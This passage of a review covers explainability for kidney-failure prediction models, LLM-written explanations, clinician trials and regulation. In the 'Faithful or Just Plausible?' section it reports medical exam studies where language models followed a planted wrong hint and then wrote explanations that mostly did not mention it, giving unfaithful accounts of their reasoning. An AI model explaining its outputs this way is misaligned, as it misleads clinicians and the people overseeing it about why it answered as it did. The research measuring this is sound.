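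Removing a feature has a similar problem. If researchers retrain the model without asthma, features such as wheezing and chronic lung disease can absorb its effect. The model may still underestimate the risk of patients with asthma, but doctors no longer have an asthma term to notice and correct. Deleting the asthma term from the finished model instead leaves the other curves unchanged. InterpretML, the software package for EBMs, includes functions for shrinking or deleting terms in a finished model, which *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) demonstrates.

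Removing a feature is more useful when it helps define the outcome. *False perfection in machine prediction* (2021) describes an experiment in which including such a feature in a GAM flattened the curves of the other features. A kidney model could have the same problem if its outcome includes an eGFR below 15. Leaving out eGFR would make the other curves more informative, but the model would lose one of the best predictors of dialysis.

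Correcting the data works well for recording errors, such as normal heart rates entered as zero. Treatment effects are much harder to correct. The pneumonia researchers could have left out patients with asthma, but the model would then have been trained on no data about them. They could also have relabelled these patients as deaths to reflect the intensive care they needed, but this would have greatly exaggerated their risk. The researchers lacked data on what happens to patients with asthma who do not receive that care, and Caruana (2017) notes that collecting it would be unethical. For some kidney drugs, researchers already have comparable data from placebo groups, such as the one in DAPA-CKD.

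## Language models that explain kidney forecasts in words

Doctors have to put a risk curve or SHAP chart into words themselves. Large language models, neural networks that generate text, can write that explanation for them. In some studies, the language model makes the forecast and explains it. In others, an ordinary model makes the forecast and the language model turns its SHAP values into prose. Kidney research has few examples of either. The review *From assistant to collaborator* covers 100 studies of AI in end-stage renal disease. Only seven used language models or agents built on them, and five of the seven had no formal validation protocol.

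### Forecasting eGFR from charts

Wu, Ku and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Renal Health Decline Forecasting via Multi-LMM Collaborative Reasoning Framework*, used multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, to forecast a patient's next eGFR. They wanted a hospital to be able to run a small open model on its own computers, with help from a stronger commercial one. Their system works in five steps:

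1. Software draws the patient's past eGFR values as a series of line charts, each with one more measurement than the one before.
2. A commercial model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, describes the turning points, recent trend and CKD stage in each chart.
3. The same Gemini model scores its own descriptions for accuracy and coherence, and the system keeps the best one.
4. A smaller model, such as Llama 3.2 or Gemma 3, receives the charts, the patient's clinical and laboratory data, and Gemini's description. It forecasts the next eGFR and then writes an explanation.
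5. The system adds the forecast, the explanation and the true eGFR to the next prompt, so that the model can correct itself.

The data were 570 observations from 50 patients of kidney specialists at two hospitals in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. About 15 of the patients formed the validation set. The table gives the average error in ml/min and as a percentage of the true eGFR:

| Model | Average error | Percentage error |
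|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.64 | 11.1% |
| Small convolutional network | 2.60 | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o alone | 2.50 | 11.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) alone | 2.76 | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) alone | 4.33 | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.2 with Gemini's descriptions and memory | 3.87 | 24.5% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) alone | 4.16 | 17.1% |
| Gemma 3 with Gemini's descriptions and memory | 3.84 | 28.3% |

The improved Llama model's average error was 55% larger than GPT-4o's, although Wu and colleagues call it comparable to the commercial models. The help also raised the percentage error of both small models. An error of 4 ml/min is 7% of an eGFR of 60 but 33% of an eGFR of 12, so the forecasts probably got worse for the patients closest to kidney failure. With 15 patients, the gap between GPT-4o and the random forest is too small to be good evidence that either is more accurate. The study doesn't test the simplest forecast,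 which is to repeat the last eGFR.

Each explanation cites the patient's data, such as the eGFR trend or urine albumin, and suggests causes that the record does not contain, such as the patient's habits or an undiagnosed illness. A doctor could ask the patient about these possible causes. But a factor missing from the model's input cannot be why the model's forecast for this patient differed from its forecast for another.

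Nobody outside the project judged these explanations. Gemini's scores apply to its own chart descriptions, not to the final explanations. Wu and colleagues show an example of a final explanation and note that experts have yet to validate the practical value of such explanations. They describe the system's interpretability as comparable to that of commercial models but don't report measuring it. They also argue that writing the explanation after the forecast grounds it in the prediction. This order helps the two agree, but the explanation plays no part in producing the forecast. After forecasting a fall, the model can produce reasons for a fall regardless of what led to the forecast.

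Newer language models have not clearly overtaken small models trained for the task. *ChronoMedicalWorld* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with the researchers' own network of 0.79 million parameters on yearly eGFR forecasts for 336 test patients. The average error was 7.96 ml/min for GPT-5.5 and 7.38 for the small network. The researchers work for a kidney-care company and trained the network on patients from the same platform as the test patients, which gave it an advantage. Both models also received details of treatment during the forecast years, which a doctor would not have in advance. The researchers prompted GPT-5.5 to return only numbers, so the study has no written explanations to assess.

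### Screening for early disease

Kabir and Munira (2026), in *LLM4CKD*, used language models to identify people who already have early CKD, most of whom will never need dialysis. Predicting kidney failure is a different task, so a good screening result is weak evidence that a language model can tell which patients in grade G4 will progress.

The main dataset has 284 people from a rural district of Bangladesh, 112 of them with CKD in stages 1 to 3. The models received up to 24 features, such as age, diabetes, anaemia and red cells in the urine, but not eGFR or ACR, which define the disease. The performance measure was balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the share of people with CKD whom a model classifies correctly and the same share for people without it. With four labelled examples in the prompt, Qwen3 reached 0.81, compared with 0.66 for TabPFN, a network designed for tables.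 With 32 examples, TabPFN reached 0.82 and Qwen3 fell to 0.76. Without examples, the best language model reached 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 of the best existing screening score.

Prompt wording greatly affected performance. Given the same nine selected features, Mistral scored 0.79 with one prompt format and 0.50, no better than chance, with another.

The language models output only a single digit, without reasons, so Kabir and Munira trained a simpler model to imitate them and applied SHAP to it to find out which features mattered. Diabetes ranked between first and fourth for all five language models, although several other features had stronger links with CKD in this cohort. The language models may have relied more on general medical knowledge than on the pattern in these patients. However, the rankings are only as accurate as the simpler model's imitation of the language models.

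A follow-up study, *Does Country Matter?* (Munira and Kabir, 2026), found that the country named in a prompt can change a model's answer, an influence that a medical explanation would be unlikely to mention. The study took 65 people with CKD whom both Qwen3 and Mistral had classified correctly, and changed only the country. Qwen3 still identified all 65 when the country was Canada, but only 50 when it was Norway or Iceland. Mistral missed at most two of them, but it wrongly flagged 20 of 91 people without CKD when the country was the United Arab Emirates. The changes did not follow real differences in how common CKD is. Because the study started from correct answers, any answer that changed became wrong, so the results don't show that naming Bangladesh gives the best accuracy overall.

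### SHAP values in prose

When a language model only puts SHAP values into words, the prediction comes from an ordinary model and a reader can check the text against the numbers. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, did this for a boosted-tree model that predicts which psychiatric patients will return to an emergency department within 30 days. The language model received the patient's data, the SHAP values, the risk thresholds and the cohort averages, so it could write, for example, that a patient's four recent visits were well above the average of about one.

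Two reviewers, a medical student and a graduate student, checked 100 of these explanations against the records and the SHAP values. Both found 99 correct on each of four criteria: facts, medical consistency, logic and agreement with SHAP. With one error in 100, the true error rate could be as high as about 5%. This is the clearest measurement of error among these studies, but it comes from psychiatry and the reviewers were not experienced clinicians.

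The criteria can also conflict. A model trained on the Carnegie Mellon data, for example, could learn to treat a proteinuria code as a sign of lower risk. A sentence reporting this would agree with SHAP but fail on medical consistency. A language model tuned to produce medically sensible text might omit or reverse the finding, and the doctor would lose a warning that something was wrong with the prediction model.

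Language models can also add causes that SHAP values don't show. In a liver disease example from *ContextualSHAP* (2025), GPT-4o explains one blood test's SHAP value by adding that the test is often related to alcohol use or bile duct problems. That may be medically sound, but the value shows only how the test changed the prediction. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* tries to prevent such additions by instructing the language model not to write causal inferences or unsupported conclusions.

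Ratings of overall quality are a poor way to tell whether a report explains a risk model's prediction. In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write reports on 120 intensive care patients, with and without the predicted risk of death and the SHAP values. Another language model, whose scores had closely matched those of clinicians, rated the reports out of 100. With the most elaborate prompt, the reports averaged 89.8 with the prediction and SHAP values and 88.6 without them, even though GPT-4o could not explain a prediction it had not seen. The choice of prompt made a difference of about 20 points.

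### A medical reason and the cause of an output

Suppose a language model forecasts that a patient's eGFR will fall from 30 to 27 and writes that heavy albuminuria speeds up the loss of kidney function. This is medically sound, but it explains the forecast only if the albuminuria affected the number. The model may have only continued the past eGFR trend. As with the attention models, a specialist can judge whether the explanation is medically sound, but not whether the model used it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same point about checklists. An answer can be correct and its stated reasoning complete even if that reasoning did not produce the answer, so testing faithfulness requires changing the input and observing the result.

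In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on three leading models of 2025, using 100 medical exam questions. Each model answered and listed its reasoning steps, supporting each step with a quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer.

The other 90% of the steps were not necessarily invented, because overlapping clues can hide the effect of removing one, as in the deletion tests of the attention models. Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. But the correction rate is based on very few questions (ChatGPT-5 got only eight wrong), and overall accuracy fell slightly after the deletions.

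Their other main test is more convincing because the researchers supplied the cause themselves. They added a hint naming a wrong answer as correct:

| Model | Correct without hint | Correct with wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 27% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 17% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 15% | 85% | Almost never |

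Following a hint can be reasonable if the model treats it as information from the user. Leaving the hint out of the explanation is harder to defend, because the reader then sees medical arguments for an answer that came largely from the hint. The explanation of a kidney forecast could mislead in the same way if a referral letter described a patient as "stable" and the model relied on that description but cited the laboratory results instead.

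In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six mostly smaller models on 150 exam questions. Removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was lower for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%). They attribute this difference to shortcuts that the models later justify in medical language. A simpler explanation may be that a model with strong evidence for the right answer can lose one clue and keep its answer, while a model that is nearly guessing may change its answer after any edit. The rate would then partly measure how close the model already was to changing its answer.

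Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited. A doctor who asks a second model for confirmation may therefore get the same forecast for mostly different reasons.

In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), a senior endocrinologist reviewed a few explanations of risk predictions made from clinical notes. Some closely matched the endocrinologist's own assessment, while others sounded plausible but emphasized weak or irrelevant signals.

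### Checks against guidelines and knowledge graphs

Software can check a written explanation against medical rules before a doctor sees it. For example, a man's eGFR might fall from 40 to 33 over two years, then to 30 in the three weeks after he starts an SGLT2 inhibitor, and a language model might forecast an eGFR of 27 next year. A rule based on KDIGO's advice on early falls in eGFR could reject any statement that the drug is harming the kidneys if the patient started it recently and eGFR has fallen by no more than 30%. It would reject that statement here, because his eGFR has fallen by only 9% since he started the drug.

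The table shows how such rules apply to four possible reasons and what the model forecasts when it is rerun with the relevant input changed. The forecasts are invented for illustration.

| Written reason | Guideline check | Changed input | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new drug is damaging his kidneys | Fails | No SGLT2 inhibitor | 27 |
| His heavy albuminuria makes further loss likely | Passes | ACR of 20 mg/g | 27 |
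| His eGFR has been falling for two years | Passes | Steady eGFR of 30 | 30 |
| He lives in Norway | Fails | Bangladesh | 25 |

The guideline check catches the false statement about the drug. It accepts the statement about albuminuria, which is medically sound, even though albuminuria had no effect on this forecast. It also rejects the statement about Norway, which accurately describes the model's behaviour and is the one its developers most need to see. A safer system would run both checks and report any influential but medically unsupported input to the developers.

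An experiment in intensive care suggests that following guidelines and staying faithful to the model can conflict in practice. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, compared a single prompt with a four-step process that included applying guidelines. In both, the same small language model explained a boosted-tree model's predictions without seeing its SHAP values. The guideline score rose from 0.14 with the single prompt to 0.76 with the four-step process. Overlap with the three largest SHAP values, where 1 would mean identical lists, fell from 0.17 to 0.08, but this fall could be due to chance because only 14 patients had both kinds of explanation and a SHAP result.

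A knowledge graph can hold many more facts than a short list of rules. It stores each fact as a link between two items, such as "SGLT2 inhibitor, lowers, albuminuria", and software can search for links that support each sentence of an explanation. *NEURON* (2026) combines a medical knowledge graph with SHAP values and written narratives to explain predictions of death. It uses a second language model to rate qualities such as perceived coherence and faithfulness. These ratings measure how faithful the text appears, so they cannot replace rerunning the prediction model with a changed input.

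Kabir and Munira note that researchers have also used language models to build knowledge graphs of CKD. Such a graph needs its own validation. Kidney specialists could compare a random sample of its links with the cited sources to estimate how many are wrong, and check the graph against a list of guideline statements to see how many are missing. If 95% of the links are correct and errors are independent, an explanation that depends on five links has about a 77% chance of having all five correct.

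Some links in the graph are true only under certain conditions. "SGLT2 inhibitors lower eGFR" is right for the first weeks of treatment but misleading over several years, so the graph has to record the time period. If the same language model writes both the graph and the explanation, the same error can appear in both and pass the check. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* recommends recording which SHAP values, thresholds and knowledge entries support each generated statement. A doctor who doubts a statement could then trace it to a number from the prediction model or to a medical source.

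## What clinicians do when shown explanations

Kidney researchers have rarely tested model explanations on the doctors meant to use them. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found no study that both explained a CKD model and showed that clinicians judged the explanations accurate or made better decisions with them. Two studies in the review compared a model with clinicians, but neither used an explanation method. No published experiment appears to test whether an explanation changes a decision about CKD progression, such as when to refer a patient or start planning dialysis. The attention-model researchers consulted nephrologists informally, but those nephrologists made no such decisions.

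In the survey *Expectation of clinical decision support systems*, 35 of 45 nephrologists rated an algorithm for CKD progression "very important".

Research on acute kidney injury has a similar gap. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of 47 intensive care studies, found that 33 included some analysis of interpretability, but few had turned it into a display for clinicians. *Interpretable machine learning-based individual analysis of acute kidney injury* grouped patients by their SHAP values over time and compared the groups with causes of injury that three nephrologists had noted from the patients' charts. The nephrologists saw neither the model's analysis nor each other's notes, so they could not simply agree with a plausible explanation. This approach was more careful than most, but it did not test how the explanations affect doctors.

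### Transplant doctors in Berlin

The experiments closest to CKD care come from the Charité hospital in Berlin, where doctors follow patients after a kidney transplant. *Evaluation of a clinical decision support system for detection of patients* (Roller, Mayrdorfer and colleagues, 2022) used boosted trees with about 300 features to predict whether a patient would reject the transplant or lose its function within 90 days. A dashboard showed the risk score, how it had changed over the past year, whether it fell in the green, yellow or red zone, and which features mattered most to the model overall and to that patient's prediction.

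Eight physicians each assessed 15 patients from their records alone, then 15 different patients with the dashboard as well. This gave one assessment of each of the 120 test patients with the dashboard and one without it. The AUROCs were:

| | Transplant failure | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Physicians alone | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Physicians with the dashboard | 0.78 | 0.63 |

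The physicians' estimates moved towards the model's scores but did not become more accurate. Physicians using the dashboard caught 59% of the transplant failures. Flagging every patient whom either the model or an unaided physician considered at risk would have caught 81%. About half of those flags would have been false alarms, roughly the same share as for physicians alone.

Junior physicians ranked patients by risk of rejection more accurately with the dashboard than without it (0.76 against 0.57), while senior physicians did worse with it (0.49 against 0.71). Only 25 patients had a rejection, so each of these figures is based on about a dozen cases. Roller and colleagues suggest that younger doctors may be more open to the technology, but chance could explain much of the difference. The study also had no group that saw the score without the features, so it can't show what the explanation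 contributed.

Samhammer, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *Nothing works without the doctor*, interviewed 14 physicians who had tried the system. Some began with the score and checked whether the record supported it. Many preferred to form their own view first, and one of them worried about becoming "lazy in thinking" otherwise. When the score differed from their own estimate, most reconsidered the case, but some disregarded the score if they couldn't understand it. One physician ignored predictions that seemed "completely absurd". Dismissing predictions in this way may explain some of the missed failures, because doctors who accept only the predictions they already agree with gain little from a model that flags different patients than they do.

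*Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospital later tried a version of the model in routine care. The researchers randomly assigned 76 transplant patients with poor kidney function to usual care with or without the model. For patients in the model group, doctors could open the predicted one-year risk of transplant failure in the health record, with five feature attributions beside it. The researchers hoped that a high score would prompt doctors to discuss dialysis, another transplant or palliative care in good time.

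After 12 months, 14 of 36 patients in the model group (39%) recalled such a conversation, compared with 16 of 40 in the control group (40%). The model ranked the patients well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but most doctors seldom looked at its score. One reported using it at every visit, and the others at no more than 30% of visits. The score was in a separate tab and triggered no alert. Some doctors also thought knowing it had no immediate consequence.

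The result doesn't rule out a useful effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 2.64. The trial recruited 76 of a planned 122 patients, and doctors in the control group held these conversations far more often than the 10–15% the researchers had expected. Osmanodja and colleagues contrast their trial with one in cancer care by Manz and colleagues, in which doctors had more conversations about serious illness when they received risk predictions together with weekly emails, lists of high-risk patients and text messages before appointments. The Berlin doctors may have needed a prompt to act, which a longer or clearer list of attributions would not provide.

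### Ordering blood with three kinds of advice

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine*, separated the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation. The 63 participants were surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. They read short patient cases, made a decision, saw the software's advice and then decided again. Each doctor saw the advice in three forms, with six cases for each: the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation in words. The researchers varied the order.

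They measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance towards the advice that a doctor moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final decision} - \text{first decision}}{\text{advice} - \text{first decision}}$$

A doctor who first orders two units of blood, sees advice to order six and settles on four has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The averages were:

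| Measure (higher is better for the software) | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust score | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Weight of advice rose the most among senior hospital doctors, from 0.34 with the result alone to 0.73 with the clinical explanation. In surgical departments it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

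None of these measures shows whether the doctors' final decisions were accurate. Suppose a patient needs 2 units, the doctor orders 2, and the software wrongly advises 6. If the doctor saw only the software's result and gave it the average weight, the order would rise to 4 units. With the clinical explanation and its average weight, the order would rise to 4.9. In this case, the explanation doctors liked best would do the most harm. Greater acceptance benefits patients only if the advice is usually better than the doctor's first decision, or if doctors accept good advice more readily than bad advice.

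It is also unclear why the clinical explanation worked. Doctors who saw it also had the SHAP chart, so it may have helped because it gave them more information or because that information was in words. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) suggests that the use of words may matter a great deal. In that study, medical students and members of the public saw explanations of a cancer risk score from SHAP and from a simpler method, Occlusion-1. They reported better understanding and more trust with Occlusion-1. But most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether an explanation was a chart or text, and what remained looked like a preference for text.

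*A machine-learning-derived online prediction model based on inflammatory and nutritional composite indicators*, a September 2026 study of acute kidney injury, cites the blood-ordering experiment to support its argument that SHAP makes a random forest "clinically transparent". The experiment shows that doctors follow advice more when it comes with a SHAP chart, but not that they understand the model.

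### When the prediction is wrong

A study can test whether explanations protect patients only if it includes wrong predictions. In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were shown some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and some from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps marking the parts of the X-ray that the model had supposedly used.

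Without a model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps for the biased predictions highlighted irrelevant areas, but the difference of about two points between showing and not showing them could easily be due to chance. Two thirds of the clinicians did not know that a model could be biased in this way.

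These were image explanations, and a SHAP chart might work better or worse. A chart that listed "age 84" as the main reason for a pneumonia diagnosis would make the bias easier to see than a bright patch over a bone would. But old age is a real risk factor for pneumonia, so a doctor might find the chart convincing. In kidney care, a false reason would often seem just as plausible.

Later studies also found that people rely too much on explained predictions. In Orlowska's thesis, clinicians used three kinds of explanation, including SHAP, when deciding whether patients with COVID-19 needed hospital care. They followed the software 86% of the time, although it was right in only half of the cases. Even if they followed every correct prediction, they also followed 72% of the wrong ones. The group was small, however. The published study from the same project, *Which explanations do clinicians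 prefer?*, had ten clinicians.

In a larger study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin conditions from images, according to the health technology news site DHInsights. They saw a model's prediction alone, with a language model's explanation, or with example images of similar conditions. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians resisted wrong predictions better than laypeople and were most accurate with the prediction alone. The language model's explanations raised people's confidence even when the prediction was wrong, and people often found vague reasons more convincing. They also relied more on the software if they saw the explanation before making their own assessment.

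In other experiments, explanations made little difference on average. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations cut it to 14.3 days, but this further change could be due to chance, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a 2023 experiment with intensive care doctors treating sepsis, found that advice with a simple explanation was no more influential than advice alone. Doctors who said the explanations were useful were no more likely to follow them.

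That last finding is a reason for caution about studies that only ask clinicians for their opinions. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care:

- an attribution for each important measurement
- a counterfactual, which shows how the patient's values would have to differ for the model to lower its alarm
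- a rule listing conditions that are enough to keep the alarm high

Clinicians reported that all three types of explanation increased their trust and understanding, attributions most of all. But the researchers had designed all five patient cases to be high-risk, and a physician on the team had confirmed that they looked high-risk, so the study can't show whether clinicians would have trusted a false alarm just as much.

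In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement between explanation methods, which is also common in kidney models. They showed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses two explanations of the same alert. For one patient, one method named the vital sign that later set off the hospital's alarm and the other missed it. The clinicians were not very worried by such conflicts as long as the alert was right, which it always was in these scenarios. A doctor on a ward doesn't yet know whether an alert is right, and might use the explanation to decide whether to believe it.

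### The false-hope argument

In 2021, before most of these experiments, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods offer a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. They noted that a heat map may show that a model used one area of an X-ray, but not whether it responded to a shadow, the edge of the heart or a label on the film. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the model used what a doctor would have looked for. The explanation can also be wrong about the model, just as the prediction can be wrong about the patient, and the doctor usually has no way to detect either error.

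Some researchers conclude that doctors should not treat an explanation as evidence that a particular prediction is right. They say trust should come from thorough testing on different groups of patients, just as doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

Part of this argument is weaker for kidney models, because SHAP values for boosted trees can be exact for a stated reference population, so the explanation need not misreport the calculation. But the doctor still has to work out how the prediction would change with a different value and whether treatment would help, because an attribution shows neither. The results of Jabbour and colleagues also fit the argument well, since clinicians were shown evidence of bias and mostly failed to use it.

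A common reply is that explanations help developers find faults. Ghassemi and colleagues accept this, and the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk is a good example. A developer can compare thousands of explanations, look up how the hospital recorded each feature and retrain the model, but a doctor in a clinic can do none of these things. *The grammar of interactive explanatory model analysis* tested the developer's task directly by having 30 people use a sequence of several complementary explanations to audit a random forest that predicts acute kidney injury in patients with COVID-19. The results suggest that such a sequence can make people more accurate and more confident in judging the model.

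Some clinicians want explanations they can compare with their own reasoning. In interviews for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, nine of 20 said they would be more confident in a recommendation, especially an unfamiliar one, if they knew the rationale. Some thought knowing it would also help them talk to the patient. A clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a July 2026 study of HIV care, would open the explanation only if the predicted risk differed from their own impression. Cardiovascular staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* suggested showing SHAP explanations first and offering counterfactuals for cases that seemed doubtful.

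Clinicians don't welcome every explanation. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, physicians who reviewed designs for a breathing-support system rejected the rule-based design. They feared it would make the model look simpler than it was, and two wrote that it gave "false security".

Clinicians can want an explanation without making better decisions once they have it, so these interviews don't refute Ghassemi and colleagues. A better objection is that explanations could help doctors catch errors in a single patient's record. Testing a model on 10,000 patients shows how often it is right in general, but it can't reveal that a clerk entered this patient's ACR as 3,000 mg/g instead of 300. An attribution that singles out the ACR would give the doctor a reason to check it.

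Researchers could test this use quite easily by planting errors in half of a set of kidney records, showing nephrologists the predicted risk with or without attributions, and counting how many errors each group found. They should also count how often the nephrologists questioned correct values, since attributions that made them doubt everything would not help. The outcome would be a decision, such as whether to refer the patient, for which the researchers would know the right answer.

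### The US test of independent review

Since 2016, US law has exempted software that supports clinicians' decisions from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the maker doesn't intend them to rely primarily on it. In guidance issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this condition and recommends that makers describe in plain language how the software reaches its output, what data they used to develop it, how well it performed in testing, and which patient information it used or lacked.

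In its revised 2026 guidance, the FDA says it generally won't enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The earlier guidance expected software to offer more than one option. The revision still requires independent review.

A doctor can check a result from the Kidney Failure Risk Equation by recalculating it, but a SHAP chart for a boosted model doesn't allow this. The FDA's guidance covers the information clinicians receive. It doesn't require makers to run an experiment, as Jabbour and colleagues did, to see whether clinicians notice when the software is wrong.

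### What a doctor receives from KidneyIntelX

Software that analyses a signal from a laboratory test can't use the exemption, and its maker has to show the FDA that the product works. In June 2023 the agency authorised KidneyIntelX.dkd, a test from Renalytix for adults with type 2 diabetes and CKD. The test measures three proteins in the blood, and an algorithm combines the results with clinical data. The doctor receives a risk level (low, moderate or high) for progressive decline in kidney function within five years, to use alongside other findings.

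The authorised result is a category without attributions, so a doctor can't tell from it how much of a patient's high risk came from the new proteins and how much from an ACR that was already in the record. Evidence about groups of patients supports the result. In a 2021 study, Chan and colleagues tested an earlier version of the algorithm on 460 patients, and about six in ten of those it classified as high-risk went on to have the outcome.

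This is close to what Ghassemi and colleagues recommend, but a doctor still needs to know which outcome "high" risk refers to. The outcome in the 2021 study included a rapid or large fall in eGFR as well as kidney failure, so most patients in the high-risk group would not necessarily need dialysis within five years. The category therefore can't replace a two-year risk from the Kidney Failure Risk Equation when a clinic decides whether to plan dialysis. A sentence defining the outcome and giving the share of similar patients who reached it would probably help the doctor more than a SHAP chart.

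### Transparency under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by an outside body. EU device rules require that assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The maker of a high-risk system must design it so that users can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy, its known risks and any features that help explain its output. The Act doesn't prescribe SHAP or any other method, so a maker could comply with a readable equation.

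As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as 2 August 2028. The following month it also proposed changing the Act so that most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them, but only for uses on a separate list, such as credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Being a medical device would not be enough to bring a model that predicts kidney failure under this right, so a patient whose clinic delayed a referral because of a low score could not use the Act to find out why the score was low.

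Makers of high-risk systems must also enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The skin study suggests a more practical measure than a warning in the manual. A kidney clinic could ask doctors to enter their own estimate of a patient's risk before the software displays its prediction. The clinic could then compare both estimates with what happened to the patients and see whether doctors were changing their minds in the right cases.
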